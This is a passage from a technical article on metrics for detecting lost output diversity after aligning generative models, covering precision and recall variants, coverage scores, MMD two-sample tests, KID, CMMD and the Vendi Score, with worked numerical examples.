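Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected failures that earlier papers had reported, added some of their own and turned them into automatic checks. They used artificial distributions for which the right behaviour is known, usually with 1,000 samples in each set, and averaged ten runs. Purpose checks require a metric to move in the right direction. If a model drops clusters, for example, a diversity metric must fall by at least 0.2 between the two ends of the test. Bounds checks require a metric to come within 0.05 of the correct value, 0 or 1, in extreme cases. When a check is run in several dimensions, often 1, 8 and 64, the metric must pass in all of them.

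They tested six pairs of metrics, the two above and four others. α-precision and β-recall fit a single ball around a chosen share of the data. Precision cover and recall cover require several samples in a ball instead of one. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage, and symmetric precision is likewise the lower of two versions of precision. Probabilistic precision and recall use a probability that decreases with distance instead of counting each sample as inside or outside a ball. The table gives the number of passes.

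| Pair | Fidelity, purpose (of 14) | Diversity, purpose (of 14) | Diversity, bounds (of 13) | Clusters dropped one by one | Clusters thinned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 8 | 5 | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| Density and coverage | 8 | 5 | 7 | Pass | Pass |
| α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 5 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Precision and recall cover | 4 | 4 | 8 | Fail | Pass |
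| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 5 | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 | 7 | 2 | Pass | Pass |

The last two columns show the diversity metrics' results on two tests. Sequential mode dropping removes nine of ten clusters one at a time, while simultaneous mode dropping makes all nine rarer together. Recall passes only the sequential test, and coverage passes both. Simultaneous dropping resembles alignment more closely, because the ideal solution of RLHF makes outputs rarer without removing them.

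In another check, for mode collapse, every diversity metric fails at its purpose. The reference distribution has two clusters that move apart, and the generated distribution is a single wide cluster that stretches to cover both. A diversity metric can reasonably stay constant, since the model still covers both clusters, or fall, since fewer samples land in them. Räisä and colleagues accept either result if the metric gives it consistently, and none does. However, this check tests the blurring of two kinds of output into one, which is almost the opposite of the narrowing people usually mean when they say alignment causes mode collapse.

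All twelve metrics also fail to detect a large difference in one feature when up to 1,000 other features are the same, because the other features dominate the distances. If tuning only made everyone in the pictures smile, for example, these metrics could easily miss the change.

Sample size affects every metric. In one test, the reference and generated samples filled two cubes that shared 20% of their volume, and both sets grew together from 100 to 10,000 samples. The test required each metric to stabilize after 1,000 samples, but none did, and many were still changing at around 10,000. None came close to the theoretically correct value of 0.2.

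Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. For example, an α-precision of 0.5 is the best achievable score in some 64-dimensional tests but indicates bad samples in lower dimensions. Density reached about 200 in some tests, although two identical distributions score about 1.

Räisä and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that their distributions are unrealistic. They reply that simple distributions isolate a single problem, and that a metric that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in harder ones. Some checks may be flawed or irrelevant to a given use, but a great many would have to be wrong for any metric to pass nearly all of them. The most important objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, and do not want reviewers to reject new metrics for failing a few checks. But they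 argue that users have to know which failures could occur in their own data, since a single one can make a result worthless.

These metrics could be more useful for measuring alignment than the list of failures suggests, because someone who compares a model before and after training can often do without correct bounds and mainly needs the score to move in the right direction. Probabilistic recall has the worst record on the bounds criterion but the best on the purpose criterion. Some failures may also be narrow. In one check, the model covers all five reference clusters and then spreads its samples over five new ones as well, and a diversity metric may fall by no more than 0.1. Coverage fails this check on the purpose criterion, but the formula above predicts a fall of 0.10 with $k=5$, so it probably missed by very little.

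### Giving coverage a scale

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, try to make absolute scores meaningful. The first problem they address is that good samples can hide bad ones. In the number-line example, each of the four generated samples contributes 2 to the average that gives the density, so the model could add four worthless samples at 30 and still have a density of 1, which looks perfect. Clipped Density limits each sample's contribution to 1, so the result would be 0.5. It also limits the radius of each reference ball to the median radius, so that isolated reference samples don't have huge balls. Finally, it divides the result by the score that the reference data get when compared with themselves.

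Limiting the radii can greatly change the density. On CIFAR-10, a generator called RESFLOW had a density of 2.47, and most of its images lay in the balls of a few unusual photographs. Four of these photographs, including one of a cat on an object of much the same colour, each had more than 10,000 generated images in their ball. With limited radii, the density fell to 0.00.

Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each reference ball, up to $k$, whereas ordinary coverage only checks whether there is at least one. A calibration curve converts the average count into a score that falls linearly as bad samples replace good ones. A score of 0.7 means the set covers the reference data as well as a mixture of 70% real samples and 30% bad ones. In the birthday example with $k=5$, Clipped Coverage would be about 0.62, while ordinary coverage is 0.80. The two distributions overlap by 0.6 (0.5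 from jokes and 0.1 from poems), so 0.62 describes the change much better.

These scores are easy to overinterpret, though. The best generators scored about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which Salvy and colleagues describe as equivalent to 40% good samples, but this doesn't mean that 60% of the pictures look bad. Top scores also rose with the size of the training set, reaching 1.0 on ImageNet, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that rise reflects better models.

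DiT with strong guidance has the perfect fidelity score on ImageNet, but this setting visibly reduced the variety of its images in the study by Stein and colleagues. Before the final step, its Clipped Density was 0.63, while the published figures imply about 0.39 for real photographs. Its images were concentrated in denser regions than real ones, and capping the score at 1 hides this. An evaluator looking for lost diversity should therefore keep the uncapped score.

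Salvy and colleagues also report good results on the checks from Räisä and colleagues, though they consider some of the criteria too harsh and one incorrect. They acknowledge that their own tests are not exhaustive and that they have no theory of how the scores behave as the sample grows without limit.

### Matching each sample only once

A single generated sample can lie in many reference balls and make all of them count as covered. *CADMA* (2026) prevents this by pairing each generated sample with at most one reference sample, and each reference sample with at most one generated sample. Two samples can be paired only if the generated one lies in the reference one's ball. On the number line, a generated sample at 0.5 covers the reference samples at both 0 and 1 but can be paired with only one of them. The capacity-aware coverage is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number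 of reference samples.

The unpaired samples give two more scores. Covered reference samples without a partner show where the model produces too little, and *CADMA* calls their share mode dropping. Generated samples that lie in a reference ball but have no partner show where it produces too much, and they make up the mode-collapse score. The method uses larger balls, with $k=70$ by default. In a large sample of the birthday messages, ordinary coverage with these balls would be almost 1, while capacity-aware coverage would be close to 0.6, with about 0.4 for mode dropping and 0.4 for mode collapse. If poems disappeared, the mode-dropping score would fall to zero, because it only counts reference samples that are still covered. The loss would then appear in the capacity-aware coverage.

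In four tests with a known correct answer, two on Gaussian data and two on CIFAR-10, capacity-aware coverage had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and about 0.21 for both ordinary coverage and recall. All the tests on real data used images, so the results may not carry over to text.

DiT with guidance is again the comparison most relevant to alignment. When the guidance scale rose from 1.5 to 4.0, precision on ImageNet rose from 0.731 to 0.926 and capacity-aware coverage from 0.786 to 0.826, but the mode-collapse score more than tripled, from 0.042 to 0.145. Coverage rose because more of the images were good enough to fall near real photographs, even though the images were clustered more closely together. Coverage against real photographs can therefore improve while a model becomes more repetitive, and the same could happen after preference tuning.

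### Variety within a kind

Besides dropping whole kinds of output, a model can make everything within one kind look alike. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, give these losses separate scores. Their example is a model of vehicles that either stops producing pickup trucks or produces nearly the same truck every time. With $R$ for the reference distribution and $G$ for the generated one, the three scores are:

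$$\text{precision cross-entropy} = \mathrm{CE}(G,R)-H(R)$$

$$\text{recall cross-entropy} = \mathrm{CE}(R,G)-H(R)$$

$$\text{recall entropy} = H(G)-H(R)$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a distribution is. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(G,R)$ is large when generated samples fall where reference samples are rare. The software estimates these quantities from distances to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Each score is zero when the two distributions are identical. Precision cross-entropy rises when the model produces unlikely samples, recall cross-entropy rises when it rarely produces common reference samples, and recall entropy falls when its outputs cluster.

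Fox and colleagues tested DiT at five levels of guidance. As the variety within each category shrank, coverage, recall cover and recall cross-entropy barely changed, while recall entropy fell clearly. They then removed categories from another model's images, 100 at a time, until 100 of the original 1,000 remained. The first three measures responded strongly, while recall entropy stayed fairly constant. An evaluator therefore needs recall entropy to detect lost variety within categories, and at least one of the other three measures to detect missing categories.

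Subtracting recall entropy from precision cross-entropy gives $\mathrm{CE}(G,R)-H(G)$, the KL divergence from the generated to the reference distribution. If the reference set comes from the base model, this is the penalty in RLHF, measured in feature space. Fox and colleagues calculated these quantities for ten-dimensional Gaussians. The divergence is 3.18 when the generated distribution has a quarter of the reference variance, and 2.92 when it has two and a half times the reference variance. The two divergences are nearly equal, but recall entropy is −6.93 in the narrow case and +4.58 in the wide one. Varied nonsense would also raise recall entropy, so it needs to be read together with precision cross-entropy.

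### How much of the training data can a model reach?

If a die is said to have 1,000 sides but 1,000 rolls show only ten different numbers, it almost certainly has far fewer sides. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to image models in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*. They find the training image most similar to each generated image, then count the different training images found. If $s$ training images can be found this way and each is equally likely, $n$ generated images should yield about $s\,(1-(1-1/s)^n)$ different ones. The Image Retrieval Score is the value of $s$ that best fits the count, divided by the number of training images.

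Even held-out real images match fewer training images than this formula predicts, because the encoders treat some training images as the closest match far too often. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore divide the model's score by the score of held-out real images. In one medical dataset, 1,277 frames from real ultrasound videos matched 1,159 of the 7,465 training videos, while generated frames matched 692. The adjusted estimate is that the generator had learned 14% of the data's diversity.

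None of the tested ImageNet models scored above 77%. In the EDM-2 family of diffusion models, the score rose from 46% for the smallest model to 77% for the second largest. Recall rose only from 0.65 to 0.71 and coverage from 0.95 to 0.97, so both barely reflected the difference. Coverage can also be high when a model severely lacks diversity. LDM, an older diffusion model, scored 16% and had a recall of 0.21, but its coverage was 0.83.

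Part of these gaps may come from the encoder, because the retrieval score used the SwAV encoder and the other metrics used Inception. The percentages are also not literal shares, since a model that received features of individual training images as prompts scored 151% on faces. None of these results measure the effect of alignment, because the models learned from image collections without preference tuning. To study alignment, an evaluator could replace the training images with base-model outputs and the held-out images with a second set of outputs from the same base model.

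### Comparing recall before and after alignment

When the reference set comes from the base model, recall is the share of base-model outputs that are close to at least one output of the aligned model. As with FID, scoring a second base-model set of the same size, for the same prompts, gives the recall of an unchanged model. This might be 0.67, as in the Gaussian test. If the aligned model scores 0.45 with the same encoder and $k$, this is evidence that its range has narrowed. The comparison is necessary because an unchanged model's recall depends on the data, $k$ and the sample size.

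Precision helps distinguish narrowing from a general shift. If tuning makes every picture brighter, the new pictures may fall outside the balls around the old ones. Precision and recall then both fall, even if the pictures are as varied as before. Narrowing is the better explanation when recall falls and precision stays high. But low precision relative to the base model does not mean low quality, because pictures unlike any the base model produced could be better. Measuring quality requires human ratings or a reference set of outputs known to be good.

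Unchanged recall is weak evidence that the model has kept its diversity, because recall misses outputs that have only become rarer, and a few broken samples can inflate it. Coverage reduces some of these problems, and Clipped or capacity-aware coverage does so better. These metrics identify which reference samples the model no longer comes near, but a person has to look at those samples to judge whether the missing outputs were insults or good poems. *CADMA* does this for a version of StyleGAN trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that the model generates too many red cars and no roosters.

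## Can an MMD test show that alignment did damage?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. It does not use FID's bell-shaped approximation or the neighbourhoods used to compute precision and recall. Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed it together with a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test can show that a model has changed after alignment, but showing that the change did harm requires other evidence.

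### Three average similarities

The calculation starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two outputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two outputs can be and still count as similar. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent outputs of the base model, and $y$ and $y'$ of the aligned model, then:

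$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The three terms are the average similarity within the base model's outputs, within the aligned model's outputs, and between the two. If the models are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The table shows one feature with $\sigma=1$. As in the FID examples, the base model follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column uses the linear kernel, $k(x,y)=xy$.

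| Aligned model | Within base | Within aligned | Between | MMD², Gaussian kernel | MMD², linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.667 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Mean 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.554 | 0.047 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | 0.577 | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Narrow peaks at −1 and 1 | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.042 | 0 |

The narrower model and the shifted model have similar totals, but they differ in the average similarity within the aligned set. That average rises from 0.577 to 0.816 when the outputs bunch together, stays the same when they only move, and falls when they spread out. Evaluators should therefore report all three averages along with the total. The linear kernel can't detect the narrowing at all, because its squared MMD is just the squared difference between the two means.

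In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) used an MMD with a cubic kernel to compare photographs with images from DiT, the diffusion model from the earlier guidance experiments. In one ImageNet category, the distance was almost equal at the weakest guidance setting (0.0128) and the next one (0.0140), but the generated images were more spread out than the photographs at the first setting and less spread out at the second.

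The two narrow peaks in the table show a limit of the within-set term. MMD detects this change much better than FID, which was almost zero. But the similarity within the aligned set is slightly lower than within the base set, as if the model had become more varied, because the bandwidth is too wide to reflect how narrow each peak is. With $\sigma=0.1$, the within-set similarity rises from 0.071 for the base model to 0.289 for the aligned one, so the three averages are worth calculating at more than one bandwidth.

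### From samples to a p-value

With $m$ outputs from the base model and $n$ from the aligned model, the usual estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version for sets of unequal size:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{j\ne j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

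The first two sums leave out the similarity of each output to itself, which is always 1. With 100 base outputs, including these self-similarities would raise the first average in the table from 0.577 to about 0.582 with no change in the model. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true value at any sample size. The estimate can therefore be slightly negative when the models are nearly the same.

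A permutation test shows whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator pools the outputs of both models, shuffles the labels "base" and "aligned", and recalculates the squared MMD for the shuffled sets. If the models were the same, the real labels would be no more special than the shuffled ones. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with an MMD}^2\text{ at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}$$

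With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. If both models answered the same prompts, the labels should be shuffled only among answers to the same prompt, so that every shuffled set keeps the original mix of prompts. Shuffling takes a lot of computation for large samples. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids shuffling by changing the statistic so that it is approximately normally distributed when the two models' output distributions are equal, with a minor loss of power.

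Power is the probability that a test rejects equality when there is a real difference of a given kind and size. It depends on the number of samples and the kernel.

### Kernel, bandwidth and power

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic and the linear one is not. With a characteristic kernel, a test will detect any fixed difference given enough samples, but the number required may be impractically large.

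At a very wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel behaves much like the linear one. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) proves that a difference in means then contributes in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, and a difference in covariances in proportion to $1/\sigma^4$. In the one-feature example, halving the spread has a larger effect than moving the mean when $\sigma=1$, but at $\sigma=10$ moving the mean gives 0.0024 and halving the spread gives 0.00004. At a very narrow bandwidth, almost no two outputs count as similar, so all three averages approach zero.

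Many researchers set the bandwidth $\sigma$ to the median distance between outputs in the pooled sample, which changes the scale of the MMD from one comparison to the next. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, instead sets the bandwidth using a separate collection of real texts and keeps it fixed for every system. The scale also depends on the number of features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that, for a fixed shift of the mean and a bandwidth close to the typical distance, the squared MMD falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of features. An MMD of 0.01 in one feature space may therefore reflect a much bigger change than 0.01 in another.

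A loss of spread is particularly hard to detect in the total when there are many features. Suppose there are 2,048 independent features, the number Inception produces, and alignment reduces the standard deviation of each by 10%. With a bandwidth of 64, about the typical distance between two outputs, the average similarity is 0.607 within the base set, 0.667 within the aligned set and 0.636 between them. The squared MMD is only 0.0014, because the between-set average is almost exactly halfway between the other two. The difference between the two within-set averages is 0.060, more than 40 times as large.

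Chen built a test that uses both MMD and the within-set difference, together with similar quantities based on nearest-neighbour ranks, and then removed one kind at a time. In samples of 200 images with 128 features, the MMD-type quantities alone detected a change in spread 7% of the time, and the within-set differences alone detected it 84% of the time. For a shift of the mean, the rates were 85% and 6%, respectively. Evaluators who worry about lost diversity should therefore run the permutation test on the within-set difference as well as on the total MMD. The direction of a change in spread is not always clear, though. For a small diffusion model, different versions of the within-set difference had opposite signs, in which case Chen's method reports a conflict instead of a direction.

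### KID and CMMD

Mikołaj Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in 2018. It keeps FID's Inception features but replaces the Fréchet distance with the squared MMD for a cubic kernel, $(x^\top y/d+1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. KID therefore doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, and it avoids FID's upward bias in small samples.

The cubic kernel compares only moments up to the third (averages of products of up to three features), so it can miss changes in the shape of a distribution. For the two narrow peaks, the one-feature version gives 0.0003, compared with 1.7 for halving the spread. In a more extreme example, Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until their Inception means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their KID was about zero, as it was for a second set of real photographs.

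KID is also poor at detecting small losses of spread in many dimensions. In Chen's simulations with 100 features, 1,000 samples in each set and a 5% reduction in the standard deviation, KID detected the difference in 8% of runs and FID in 75%. Chen's Gaussian-kernel test, which includes the within-set difference, detected it in 99% with 100 samples.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD, which changes both the encoder and the kernel. Its encoder is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, whereas Inception was trained on about a million images without captions. CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

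In one test, Muse, a text-to-image model, was stopped before it had finished refining its images. Three raters then compared the finished and unfinished images for each of 1,633 prompts.

| | Finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three distances, so only CMMD agreed with the raters. KID was wrong in the same way as FID, which suggests that the problem lies in the Inception features and not just the Fréchet formula. CMMD also gave consistent values with small sets of images, while FID needed more than 20,000. But this human study covered one generator and a deliberate loss of quality, so it doesn't show that CMMD detects a loss of diversity after alignment. Another limitation is that CLIP was trained mainly on natural images and lacks the specialist knowledge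 to judge medical scans, as *M3-Score* (2026) points out.

CMMD's bandwidth matters more for measuring diversity than for measuring image quality. In the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues explain that they chose the Gaussian kernel because, unlike KID's, it captures differences of every order. But CLIP vectors have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and with a bandwidth of 10 every similarity lies between 0.98 and 1. CMMD is then almost exactly ten times the squared distance between the two sets' mean vectors. It still detects some narrowing, because the mean of a set of unit-length vectors gets longer as they point in more similar directions. But two sets with the same mean vector would score near zero, however much they differed in other ways. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the bandwidth had little effect on the trends they studied,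 but those concerned image quality. For diversity, a bandwidth close to the typical distance between images is safer.

### Testing the outputs of language models

Companies that run open language models for customers sometimes alter them, for example by rounding the weights to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to detect such changes from the outputs alone. In the main experiments, each model continued 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The kernel compared only continuations of the same passage, counting the positions where they had the same token.

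Comparing answers to the same prompt also reveals a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, which a pooled FID can miss. In the earlier example, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt would rise from 0.56 to 1 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.3. A separate FID for every prompt would need far more than the ten continuations per passage.

At a 5% significance level, their test had a median power of 77.4% against rounded and watermarked versions of five models, but its power varied widely. It detected 8-bit rounding 79% of the time in Llama-3 8B but only 8% of the time in its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, hardly more than the 5% false alarm rate expected for identical models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same kind of test had even less power against rounded versions of smaller models, always below 20% and usually close to 5%.

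In the experiment most relevant to alignment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, so training on one kind of task had measurably changed the model's behaviour on another.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. On a set of programming problems, they also compared the MMD between two services with the difference in their accuracy. The MMD explained only 39% of the variation in that difference ($R^2=0.392$). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equally low accuracy, because one service gave wrong code and the other gave nonsense.

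Gao and colleagues' kernel is not characteristic, because it compares how often each token appears at each position but not which tokens appear together. Suppose the base model answers two yes-or-no questions independently, with each answer equally likely, and the aligned model always gives the same answer to both. The number of possible outputs falls from four to two, but the MMD is zero and the within-set similarity does not change. An encoder-based kernel may detect such changes. *Open CDLM*, for example, represents each text by the internal states of GPT-2-large and applies a Gaussian kernel to them.

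Other recent tests measure similarity differently. *AgentProv* (2026) checks language models that choose between software tools. Its kernel is 1 if two runs of the same task template produced the same choice and 0 otherwise. This kernel is characteristic because there are finitely many choices, and the squared MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of choice frequencies. *ASK-NN* (2026) tests for drift in text with nearest neighbours instead of kernels.

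### Significant change and harmless change

The null hypothesis of an MMD test is that the model has the same output distribution before and after alignment. This is almost certainly false, because alignment is meant to change the distribution. With a characteristic kernel and enough samples, the test will reject the null hypothesis whether or not alignment did damage.

In the original birthday example, alignment nearly eliminated the insults. With a kernel that is 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is 0.043, and a few hundred messages from each model would almost certainly give a significant result. The within-set similarity, which here is the chance that two messages are of the same kind, rises from 0.38 to 0.50, so the model has become narrower. But it has lost only insults. As with the KL divergence, the numbers would be the same if it had lost the friendly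 Welsh messages instead.

A non-significant result does not prove safety either, because the test may have had too little power. Suppose 1% of the base model's messages are in Welsh and alignment removes them all. With 250 messages from each model, even a two-sided test that counted only Welsh messages would reach significance at the 5% level only if the base model's sample contained at least six, which happens about 4% of the time. An MMD test on all the messages would probably do no better, because it is not designed to detect this difference specifically.

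Evaluators can measure the test's power before they interpret a non-significant result. They can mix a known share of altered outputs into a second set from the base model, repeat the test many times and count the rejections. If the test almost always detects the smallest change that would matter, a non-significant result is informative. Better still, they can compare a confidence interval for the distance with an equivalence margin fixed in advance.

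MMD tests are most useful where alignment was not supposed to change anything. After training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, for example, a developer could compare its translations, recipes and code with the base model's. Both models should run on the same system with the same sampling settings, because Gao and colleagues found that a change in temperature, the setting for randomness, is easy to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider. MMD cannot serve as an independent check if the developers trained the model to keep it low, as Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*.

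Given the result with computer code, many of these tests will probably reject. A rejection shows where to look, and the three averages indicate whether the outputs have narrowed or only moved, but someone still has to read the outputs. Where an automatic checker exists, building it into the kernel can replace some of this reading. If $k(x,y)$ is 1 when both answers to a problem are correct and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD for that problem is the squared difference between the two models' rates of correct answers. The test then ignores changes in style and responds only to changes in skill, and the two rates show whether the aligned model got better or worse.

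## How is diversity measured without a reference set?

One part of the MMD calculation, the average similarity within a single set of outputs, needs no reference set. Many diversity measures likewise use only a single set of outputs. The evaluator computes the measure for the base model's outputs and again for the aligned model's, then compares the two numbers. These measures respond only to variety, so a model that drew only cats before alignment and draws equally varied dogs afterwards gets the same score.

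### Distances between images

For images, evaluators usually generate several pictures from one prompt and average the distances between all pairs. A common distance measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features at each position, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. Two pictures that show the same dog in opposite corners can therefore have a large LPIPS distance.

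DreamSim, a newer distance that its developers also trained to match human judgments, turns each whole picture into one vector. Passaro and colleagues use the average cosine distance between these vectors as a diversity score. If $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors of two independent pictures, scaled to length 1, the score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[1-z^\top z'] = 1-\|\mathbb{E}[z]\|^2$$

The score therefore depends only on the length of the average vector. It is 0 if all the pictures are the same and close to 1 if their vectors point in so many directions that they cancel out. But a model that alternates between two unrelated pictures gets the same score, 0.5, as a model whose pictures are all different but have an average similarity of 0.5.

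### Wording and meaning in text

Suppose a base model is asked three times for its favourite city and answers "My favourite city is Rome", "My favourite city is Lagos" and "My favourite city is Lima". After alignment, it answers "My favourite city is Rome", "Rome is the city I love most" and "No city beats Rome for me". The table shows four measures of diversity for these answers, assuming that the software's judgments of meaning match a person's.

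| Measure | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inference score per pair of answers | +1 | −1 |
| Meaning clusters | 3 | 1 |
| Average distance, if only the city counts | 1 | 0 |

The distinct n-gram score is the number of distinct sequences of $n$ words divided by the total number of such sequences. The base model's answers contain 12 pairs of adjacent words, of which 6 are distinct, so the score for $n = 2$ is 0.5. All 15 pairs in the aligned model's answers are distinct, which gives a score of 1. The wording has become more varied, even though the answers now name only one city.

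The inference score uses a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives each contradiction 1 point, each implication −1 and each neutral pair 0. The score suits questions whose answers can contradict each other. Two unrelated short stories are usually neutral, so a varied set of stories can score about 0, no better than a set whose contradictions and implications cancel out.

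Software counts meaning clusters by grouping answers that mean the same thing, for example answers that imply each other. The count depends on the grouping rule, because A can match B and B can match C even when A and C do not match. A plain count also ignores how common each meaning is, so it stays at 2 when a model goes from five jokes and five poems to nine jokes and one poem.

The last row stands in for the most common measure of diversity in meaning, the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings (the vectors a text encoder produces). Real encoders also respond to wording and style, so the actual value would fall by less than the drop from 1 to 0 shown here.

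Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning have also moved in opposite directions in real training, as in the creative answers that GX-Chen and colleagues scored. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a much larger gap in stories by Olmo 3, an open language model. A wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who saw only the wording score would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

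### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates how many completely different outputs a set is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its effective number of species. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for unrelated ones, then writes the similarities of all $n$ outputs into a matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is:

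$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The exponent is the entropy of the eigenvalues, with $0\log 0$ counted as 0. For four outputs:

| Outputs | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi Score | Average distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Four unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1 |

The Vendi Score falls from 2 to 1.38 when five jokes and five poems become nine jokes and one poem, if all jokes count as identical to each other and all poems do too.

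Average distance compresses large differences in diversity. Suppose a model has $m$ equally likely kinds of output, with distance 0 between outputs of the same kind and 1 between outputs of different kinds. The average distance between two random outputs is then $1-1/m$. When the number of kinds falls from ten to five, the average distance falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, while the Vendi Score halves from 10 to 5. In this case, an average distance $d$ can be converted to the effective number of kinds as $1/(1-d)$.

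When items can be partly similar, average distance and the Vendi Score can rank models in opposite orders. Sixteen pictures made up of eight copies each of two unrelated images have an average distance of 0.53 and a Vendi Score of 2. Sixteen different pictures, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other, have a slightly lower average distance, 0.50, but a higher Vendi Score, 7.1. Friedman and Dieng found a real example among molecule generators. One generator ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by Vendi Score, because its molecules included many clusters of identical or nearly identical copies.

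The kind of diversity the score measures depends on the similarity function. When Friedman and Dieng measured similarity by overlap in word sequences, sets of five human-written captions scored 4.88 on average, which means the captions in each set had little wording in common even though they described the same picture.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an adjustable order $q$, which sets how much rare outputs count. The original Vendi Score has order 1. Suppose 1% of a model's messages are in Welsh and the similarity function only distinguishes languages. If alignment removes the Welsh messages, the order-1 score falls from 1.06 to 1, and the score with $q=0.1$ falls from 1.72 to 1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order helps detect the loss of rare outputs if the sample is large enough to contain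 them, but it also gives more weight to rare broken outputs.

### One prompt or many prompts

All these measures can apply to several answers to one prompt or to answers to many prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) separated the two and remains a standard reference, although its models are now old. The study trained LLaMA 7B, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts. It compared the version after supervised fine-tuning, which served as the base model, with the same version after RLHF, which served as the aligned model.

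Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $O_i$ is the set of summaries of post $i$, $o_i$ is the first of them and $D$ is any diversity measure, the two scores are:

$$\text{per-prompt diversity}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}D(O_i)$$

$$\text{across-prompt diversity}=D(\{o_1,\dots,o_{500}\})$$

Across-prompt diversity, like a pooled FID, can stay the same even if the aligned model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A fall in across-prompt diversity means that answers to different prompts have become more alike. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that a model can also give varied answers to each prompt but have very little variety overall. For example, a chatbot could choose from the same ten stock replies whatever the user writes.

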